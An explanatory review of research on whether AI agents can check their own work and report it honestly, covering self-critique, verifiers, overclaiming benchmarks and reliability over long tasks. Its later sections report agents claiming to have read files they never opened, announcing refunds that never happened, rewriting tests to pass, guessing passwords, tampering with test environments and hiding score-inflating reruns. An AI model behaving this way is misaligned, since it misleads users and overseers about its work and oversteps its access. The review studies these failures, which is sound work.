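In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If the verdict was "wrong", GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier answers and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. Other conditions replaced the GPT-4 judge with a sound verifier. In some of these, GPT-4 learned only that its answer was wrong. In others it also received the first error, or received the original prompt again with no history. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

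| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

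Self-critique did worse than a single answer on three of the four types of problem. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, typically because it invented a link between two points of the same colour. It also rejected 100 of 103 correct plans in the disguised Blocksworld. The system therefore discarded correct answers and kept running until it reached the limit.

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because GPT-4's verdicts on that task were right 87% of the time. But it accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions, and each new round gave another wrong expression a chance to pass. If the rounds were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong expressions would be 1 − 0.896¹⁵, or about 81%. A checker that seems fairly accurate on single answers can be very unreliable when an agent keeps trying until an answer passes.

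The same effect helps explain a high figure in an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). When GPT-4 critiqued its own Blocksworld plans, 45 runs ended with an invalid plan, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those plans. But a run normally ended because GPT-4 had approved a plan, so the final plans were mostly ones it had already accepted. In a separate test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 19%.

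Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that detailed criticism adds little. Their graph colouring results support this, since sending the same prompt again worked as well as anything else. But criticism did help in Blocksworld, where naming the first error solved 87 problems and repeating the prompt solved 68 with the same number of tries. Repetition uses far fewer tokens, though, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

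These results also come from a 2023 model that normally gave its verdict without working through the problem. Prompting GPT-4 to check step by step raised the accuracy of its verdicts in the Game of 24 from 87% to 98.8%, and the self-critique system solved 32 problems instead of 3. These checks used about 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, however, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers, and the system solved none of the problems. Later reasoning models write out such steps by default, so GPT-4's error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

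### Ten agents at the command line

Agents at a command line can run their programs and inspect the results, as well as reread their answers. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues measured how well this works for ten models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. Each model attempted every task three times in the same simple harness, which didn't tell the models to test their work.

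An agent's final result doesn't show whether its checks were any good, because a correct solution may have been right from the start or fixed after a test exposed an error. The researchers therefore looked for the point in each run when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. Three language models read the record of the run, identified the tool call where this happened, and classified what the agent's next round of checks revealed. A majority vote usually settled disagreements.

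The researchers then set up a fresh copy of the environment and replayed the agent's recorded commands up to that point. They ran the benchmark's official evaluator to determine whether the solution was actually correct, and compared this with the outcome of the agent's own check. The replay produced a usable grade in 98% of cases.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its first complete proof contained an error, so it failed the official evaluation when replayed. The agent ran the Coq compiler, which reported the faulty line. The agent then rewrote that step, recompiled the proof without errors and stopped. In the study's terms, this was a wrong solution, a check that exposed the error and a successful repair.

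On average across the ten models, agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. The first round of checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the incorrect solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors their checks exposed.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions exposed by first check | Exposed errors repaired | Passing solutions that were correct | Final result correct |
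|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Every model benefited from continuing to work, with gains of 14.6 to 36.5 points.

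The stronger models exposed a smaller share of their errors than the weaker ones, but they aren't necessarily worse at checking. They make fewer obvious mistakes, such as programs that crash, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to find. Their advantage was in repair, where GPT-5.5 succeeded about three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

Agents also corrected many errors that the first round of checks had missed. About 51% of GPT-5.5's first solutions were wrong. Multiplying this by the shares that it exposed and repaired gives a gain of 19 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by 29. The other ten points must have come mainly from solutions whose first check had found nothing wrong, so the figure of 61.43% understates how many errors agents find by the end of a run.

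It may be too generous in another respect, because the labelling instructions counted an error as exposed if the output contradicted the task, even when the agent didn't notice at first. Some failures to repair an error may therefore have been failures to notice it. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time.

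### What a passed check is worth

The average correct solution passed the agent's check 90% of the time, and yet only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. This happens because most first solutions were wrong. Let *c* be the share of solutions that are correct, *p* the share of correct solutions that pass, and *w* the share of wrong solutions that pass. The chance that a passing solution is correct is

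*cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*w*)

If an agent solves 31 of 100 tasks correctly on its first attempt, and 90% of those correct solutions pass its own checks, about 28 correct solutions pass. If 39% of the 69 wrong solutions also pass, that adds about 27 wrong ones. Only 28 of the 55 passing solutions, or 51%, are then correct.

If the tasks are easier and the agent gets 80 right, about 72 correct solutions pass, along with about 8 of the 20 wrong ones. About 90% of the solutions that pass are now correct, although the check is no better than before.

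These examples apply averages across ten models to one imaginary agent, so they are only illustrative. *w* may not stay at 39% as the agent improves, and for GPT-5.5 it was about 50%. With GPT-5.5's own figures, the formula gives 64%, which agrees with the measured value.

If an agent's tests pass incorrect work and the agent stops there, it will wrongly tell its user that it succeeded. To judge how much to trust a report of success, users need to know both how thorough the tests were and how often the agent gets that kind of task right.

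### When the agent can't observe success

More checking won't help if the agent has no access to the relevant evidence. In a July 2026 pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi had an agent revise a web app's sign-up pages to get more people to register. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as text length, page size and the number of steps. The researchers kept it on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

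Each run had six rounds of changes, and one of three evaluators decided which changes to keep. The first accepted the agent's claims. The second, a stronger language model, read the files, the latest changes and its earlier verdicts, and was told to reject changes that lacked good evidence. The third kept a change only if sign-ups rose in the simulator. Each evaluator had three runs.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes failed to increase sign-ups. The stronger model was a better judge than the agent, but 44% of the changes it accepted failed to help, and it rejected 37.5% of the changes that did help. Sign-ups averaged 33.3 at the start and rose to 76.7 with the agent's own verdicts, 86.7 with the stronger model's and 113.0 with the simulator's.

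In one run that used the agent's own verdicts, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing unnecessary steps and rewriting the landing page. It then added a customer testimonial and other features that usually seem sensible, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent could not have learned from the files that this simulator penalised longer pages so heavily.

For comparison, Park and Choi gave the same kind of agent a task with a visible specification. It required a page with a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model's rate of wrongly accepted changes fell from 44% to zero because it could compare the page with each requirement. The rate for the agent's own verdicts was still 50% because that evaluator accepted every claim without comparing anything.

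The experiment is small, and the third evaluator couldn't accept a harmful change by definition, so its perfect record isn't a finding. An outside measurement such as the simulator prevents an agent from relying on its own optimism, but it can still reward the wrong change. When the agent removed the step that verifies email addresses, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and many website owners would agree with that decision.

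People can make an agent's checks more reliable by writing down what a finished job must contain. If success depends on how customers behave, the agent needs access to customer data.

### Learning to check one's own mistakes

Training can improve both checking and repair. The usual way to pass on a skill from a strong model to a weaker one is to train the weaker model on the stronger one's complete runs. Luo and colleagues noted that the weaker model then learns how the stronger model checks the stronger model's solutions, but later has to deal with its own, which contain different mistakes.

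In their alternative, the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, tests the solution, repairs any faults and tests it again. The researchers keep only the successful runs and train the student to reproduce the teacher's part. Some of the student's solutions are already correct, so the student can also learn when to leave a solution alone.

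The table gives success rates for three student models. The training did not include SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software faults. Both training methods used the same tasks, with about 7,500 examples for each student.

| Student | TerminalBench: untrained | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher takes over | SWE-bench: untrained | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
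| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Training on complete runs badly damaged the students' ability to fix software bugs, while the takeover method mostly preserved or improved it. On TerminalBench, the takeover method beat the untrained models by an average of 12.7 points. About 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions, although the students had trained only on what the teacher did after the first solution. The other 7.2 came from later improvements. Those gains combine better detection of errors with better repair, so it's unclear which of the two the students learned.

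The researchers also trained the 9B model to continue from solutions by other models, to test whether it matters that the mistakes are the student's own. It scored 33.3% after training on its own solutions and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. This gap of about four points is larger than the run-to-run variation in either setting, though each score is an average of only three runs.

### Training models to judge proofs

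Written mathematical proofs are harder for an agent to check because it can't run them through a compiler. A model trained only to reach the right final answer may get there by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier could easily find flaws in them.

The verifier was built first. Mathematicians scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a serious error. The verifier had to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

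This left a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 but justify the score with errors that weren't there. The researchers therefore also trained the model in meta-verification, which means judging whether the flaws named in an analysis are real and justify the score. Once the verifier's reward included this judgement, the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

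The proof writer then learned to assess its own work. After each proof, it writes an analysis and gives itself a score. In the correct format, its reward is

0.76 × *proof score* + 0.24 × *accuracy of its own score* × *quality of its analysis*

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails. It gets the full reward of 1 only if it writes a correct proof and recognises that it is correct. The best strategy is therefore to look for flaws and fix them before answering.

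For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed every check. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its work. These results are much stronger evidence of self-checking than the 2023 experiments offered, though the system needed special training and a great deal of computation.

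*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends this approach to more advanced mathematics, using a verifier whose reward depends on how well its analysis agrees with an expert's. The system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. On proofs held back for testing, it scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that penalises both accepting false proofs and missing correct ones. It clearly beat GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

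Requiring all eight checks to approve a proof catches more flaws but also rejects more correct proofs. If each check had a 40% chance of finding a subtle flaw, and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all eight only 1.7% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, about a third of correct proofs would fail at least one check. Because the checks use the same model, they are likely to miss some of the same flaws, so the real chance of missing a flaw would be higher than in this calculation.

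Expert labels are expensive, and labels from another model may contain that model's errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) therefore uses the proof checker Lean to produce training labels for a small, four-billion-parameter verifier, which reads a proof in ordinary language and labels each step as correct or incorrect. In the accompanying benchmark, a proof counts as correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. Lean guarantees that the formal proof is valid, but a model still judges whether it matches the original.

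## Do agents report accurately what they did?

An agent that misses a mistake in its work can still report truthfully what it did and which tests it ran, but in experiments published in 2026, agents often failed to do so. Some claimed to have read hundreds of files they had never opened, and others told customers about refunds that weren't in the company's database.

### Four failures that can look the same

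Each of these failures may reach the user as the same message that the job is done, but different evidence exposes each one.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | An agent counts the log lines containing "timeout", misses those with "Timeout" and reports the wrong total | A correct count |
| False success | An airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it | The state of the environment |
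| Overclaim | An agent opens one of 240 proofs and reports reading them all | The agent's own trajectory |
| Reward hacking | An agent told to repair a program rewrites the test so that the broken program passes | A comparison of its actions with the intended task |

The categories overlap. The agent that miscounts also produces a false success if it says the job is complete, because any untrue claim of success counts as one. An agent can overclaim even when the work is correct, for example by approving 240 sound proofs without reading them. Better tests reduce undetected errors, but they don't help when the agent's context already contains evidence that its report is wrong.

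### Claiming to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five long but feasible review tasks. The tasks were to audit software security, review software infrastructure, decide whether to release a payments service, check mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from a backlog of 519 documents. In their prompts, the researchers did not pressure the agents to cheat, and they asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

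The benchmark, OverclaimBench, covers twelve models, with 20 runs per model on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and each task's files all fitted in their context windows.

To measure coverage, the researchers listed every line that appears in only one file. They counted a file as "touched" if one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. They also counted reads by subagents, helper agents started by the main agent. A language model then compared the final report with the list of untouched files.

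Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. In total, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, or about 55% of all runs.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those: false claim | Of those: silence | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
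| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| All twelve | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

Of the twelve models, Opus 5 and Luna differed most in how accurately they reported an incomplete review. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about this than weaker ones.

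In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra made a subtler omission after one release check. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't say that it had never opened 85 of them. One sentence would have been enough to disclose this. In one proof review, by contrast, Opus 5 named the 113 proofs in one folder that it hadn't read and called them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

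### How far to trust these rates

The benchmark's coverage rule is lenient, and a stricter one would count more reports as false. A file counts as touched even if a search returns only one line of it, and only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines. It told the user it had read all 240, and the benchmark didn't count this as an overclaim.

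The claim that agents misled by omission is easier to dispute than the finding that 52.8% made explicit false claims. A person planning a team's work might sensibly search the backlog instead of opening every document, and Smyth and colleagues accept that selective reading can be legitimate. But the prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention the documents it hadn't opened failed to answer the question.

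The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a fairly easy task because it was given the list of untouched files and only had to interpret the report. The researchers repeated its judgement eight times for each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or just didn't mention the untouched files, which doesn't affect the combined rate. The judge could still be consistently biased, since it was a Claude model judging other Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1 were slightly lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but that the models released between them were not, which makes that particular bias less likely here.

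The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and can't be generalized to all agent work.

### What the false reports concealed

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

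The difference mostly reflects how much the agents read. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and under 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the errors were hard to spot. But these agents' users at least knew the review was incomplete.

Models sometimes read a file and still missed its defect. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. In some of these runs, the model also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

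In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Despite that rise, users received fewer misleading reports. They fell from 46% to about 31% of all 600 runs in each condition, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The published averages imply that incomplete reviews also missed a smaller share of the files, about 8% with subagents compared with 23% without. A main agent may not notice a small gap if its only evidence is a subagent's statement that the work is finished. The false claim may then come from the subagent.

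### When the database contradicts the agent

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the environment. The customer-service part of the study used 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Software compared each run's final database with the required result and found 1,730 failures.

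The closing messages were then sorted by matching them against a set of text patterns. A failed run counted as a false success if its message used a phrase such as "has been processed" and contained no apology, refusal or handover to a person. There were 616 false successes, which made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen often explained why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

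These labels are less exact than the definition. An agent that truthfully says it has cancelled a booking, but forgets the customer's second request, would fit the pattern for false success. A person checked 200 runs and agreed with 91.5% of the labels, so the method classifies the tone of the messages well, but it doesn't establish that every action the agents mentioned was missing.

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it had only 15 false successes, so another difference between the domains could explain the gap.

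The study's highest figure, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, where an agent can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani counted only failed runs with an explicit status, and only from the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail". In 1,425 of these 1,879 runs, the agent had reported "success". The figure therefore doesn't apply to all agents, or even to all AppWorld runs, and the models were old: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

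A user may care more about how often a claim of success is wrong. The same two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false. Like a passed self-check, such a claim is weak evidence of success when the agent fails most of its tasks.

### Why model judges miss false successes

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's record and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini, on the customer-service runs. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

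No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt. Giving the judges the task specification didn't help, nor did having them work through the record turn by turn. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, they rated those with honest closing messages as more likely to have failed than those with false ones.

Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so the message is only part of the explanation. The judges also couldn't inspect the final database and had to reconstruct what had happened from the conversation, whereas OverclaimBench's judge had a list of the files the agent hadn't touched.

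A simple classifier did much better. It counts words and pairs of words in each run, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns which combinations are associated with false success. On tasks absent from its training, it scored about 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

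Since wording also determined the labels, the classifier might have learned only the labelling rule. But a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well in a test on randomly chosen runs, so that is unlikely to be the full explanation. The score fell to about 0.67 when the classifier was moved between airline and retail tasks, which means a company would need labelled examples of its own.

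The AppWorld comparison is much less useful. The judges scored at most 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but every run they were scored on had failed. They had to separate runs where the agent claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. A judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The classifier could score well just by reading the agent's status message, which reveals whether the agent claimed success, so the 0.95 isn't evidence that it can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

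### How training could reward a false report

If the grader that sets a run's reward sees only the final report, it can't tell a complete review from a claim of one.

This example uses invented rewards for four attempts at the same review. One agent reads every file and earns 1. Another reads a few, claims to have read them all, and also earns 1. Two more read a few and say so, earning 0.6 each. The group average is 0.8, so the honest complete review and the false claim each score +0.2 relative to it, while the honest partial reviews each score −0.2. Training then makes the false claim more likely and admitting to a partial review less likely.

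Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation in which no grader is fooled. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does what it reports, the rewards never distinguish finishing the work from saying it is finished. The difference appears only later, when a job is tedious and claiming to have finished it takes much less effort than doing it. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation.

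There is some evidence for the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have helped without solving the problem, but nobody ran the same models without it to find out. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting that one skipped half of a possible task.

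### Passing the test without doing the task

Reward hacking is easier to measure when there is no honest way to pass. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives coding agents instructions and tests that contradict each other. For example, the instructions might ask for a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so the pass rate measures how often agents exploit the tests, perhaps by editing the test file or writing code that recognises the test's inputs. The pass rate indicates how willing an agent is to cheat when honest work can't pass, but not how often it cheats on ordinary tasks.

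Anthropic found that some of its training had rewarded hacking. A small share of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so models earned reward by guessing common ones. In a later test with similar login screens, every production Claude model tried to guess or obtain credentials on every task. Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the test environment in about 20% of runs.

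On other new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 engaged in reward hacking around 15% of the time. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments encouraged hacking or made it easy. Anthropic has temporarily removed them from future training. Its staff had originally checked these environments with weaker models, which couldn't find some of the hacks.

### Research reports that oversell the result

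False reporting and reward hacking occurred together in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable achieved no improvement.

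Both models reported better results than their methods justified, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from those that scored well by chance. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The logs show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its repeats at all.

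The reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or relied on earlier work. Owen and Bye say that this wasn't directly untrue, and that the behaviour could involve confusion as well as deliberate cheating. Models do seem to judge novelty badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's November system card, where Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work in a biology exercise. Poor judgement could explain why the reports exaggerated novelty, but not why Sol didn't report reruns that it knew would inflate its score.

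### Are newer models more honest?

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain mixed evidence. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure, and more often agreed to say something it knew to be false when the system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low.

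A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's next card, that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score doesn't measure whether this awareness made the model more or less honest, so it is hard to know how well the audits predict behaviour in ordinary use.

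According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's June card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the card also acknowledges occasional cheating. The two companies don't use a common test, so readers can't rank their models from the cards. OverclaimBench could provide a ranking, but its published results don't include Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or anything later.

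Epoch did test those two models on its research task, although both had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from the human one, but never mentioned its source. Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, presented a change that contributed little to the score as its main novelty.

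## Does one success predict the next, and do longer tasks fail more?

A company that lets an agent process refunds needs to know whether the agent will handle tomorrow's request as well as today's. An average success rate isn't enough to predict this, because it doesn't show whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents tend to repeat both their successes and their failures. They also fail more often on longer tasks, but researchers disagree about why, and nobody knows how long a task an agent can be almost certain to finish.

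### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. Two agents with the same success rate can have very different scores:

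| Agent | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first measure is useful when a sound verifier can pick out the correct attempt, as Lean can with proofs. A refund desk has to get every request right the first time, so pass^k is more relevant there.

With only a few runs, raising an agent's pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent passes four of five attempts at a task, this method gives 0.8 cubed, or 51%, for pass^3. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of three attempts that contain only passes. Four of the ten groups qualify, so the estimate is 40%.

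### The same tasks fail again

In the EvoSkill v2 experiments, Huang and colleagues ran each test task three times. Without any added skills, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent passed 26% of its attempts at the spreadsheet tasks. Of the tasks it failed at least once, it failed all three attempts on nine in ten. If every attempt had had a 26% chance of passing, that share would have been about 41%. For Claude Haiku 5.5 on the banking tasks, the share was about six in ten, compared with 38% by the same calculation.

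Retrying therefore helped little on the spreadsheet tasks. Some of the repeated failures happened because the agent lacked an instruction it needed, which Huang and colleagues could supply. Over two rounds of skill writing, the number of the 57 training tasks that the agent failed every time fell from 43 to 9. But the number with mixed results rose from 4 to 12, so the agent became less predictable on some tasks as it improved.

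Software tasks show the same tendency. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published the results of thousands of repeated attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

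Some of this agreement could have come from a shared problem, such as a broken server that affected several runs at once. Zhao compared runs that started together with runs that started at different times and found no clear difference in how often they agreed, although the test could easily have missed a small difference.

### Small errors over many steps

There is a simple argument that agents must fail on long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for 10 steps, about one half for 70 and 13% for 200. Small improvements are valuable by the same arithmetic, because at 99.9% per step the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps.

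The argument assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, while in the tenth the agent misunderstands the task and gets one step in ten wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent now completes a 70-step job 90% of the time.

It also assumes that the agent can't recover from mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and the task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 70 steps to 138. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate falls to 0.1% and the length rises to 693. Agents do repair many of the errors that their own tests expose, so calculations from raw error rates will often underestimate their chance of success.

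### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent usually spends much less time on a task than the person would.

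Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. The version they study has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Several engineers attempt each task, typically making about four attempts in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. It then runs each agent on the tasks several times and fits the curve

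ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how fast success falls with length.

Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.7. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so log₂ *t* is 4.2/0.7 = 6 and the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is about 16 minutes. With these values, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success.

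Real agents show a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that both doubled about every 200 days.

Repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome, so GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes probably means that it passes most 25-minute tasks nearly every time and fails the others nearly every time, rather than passing each one four times in five.

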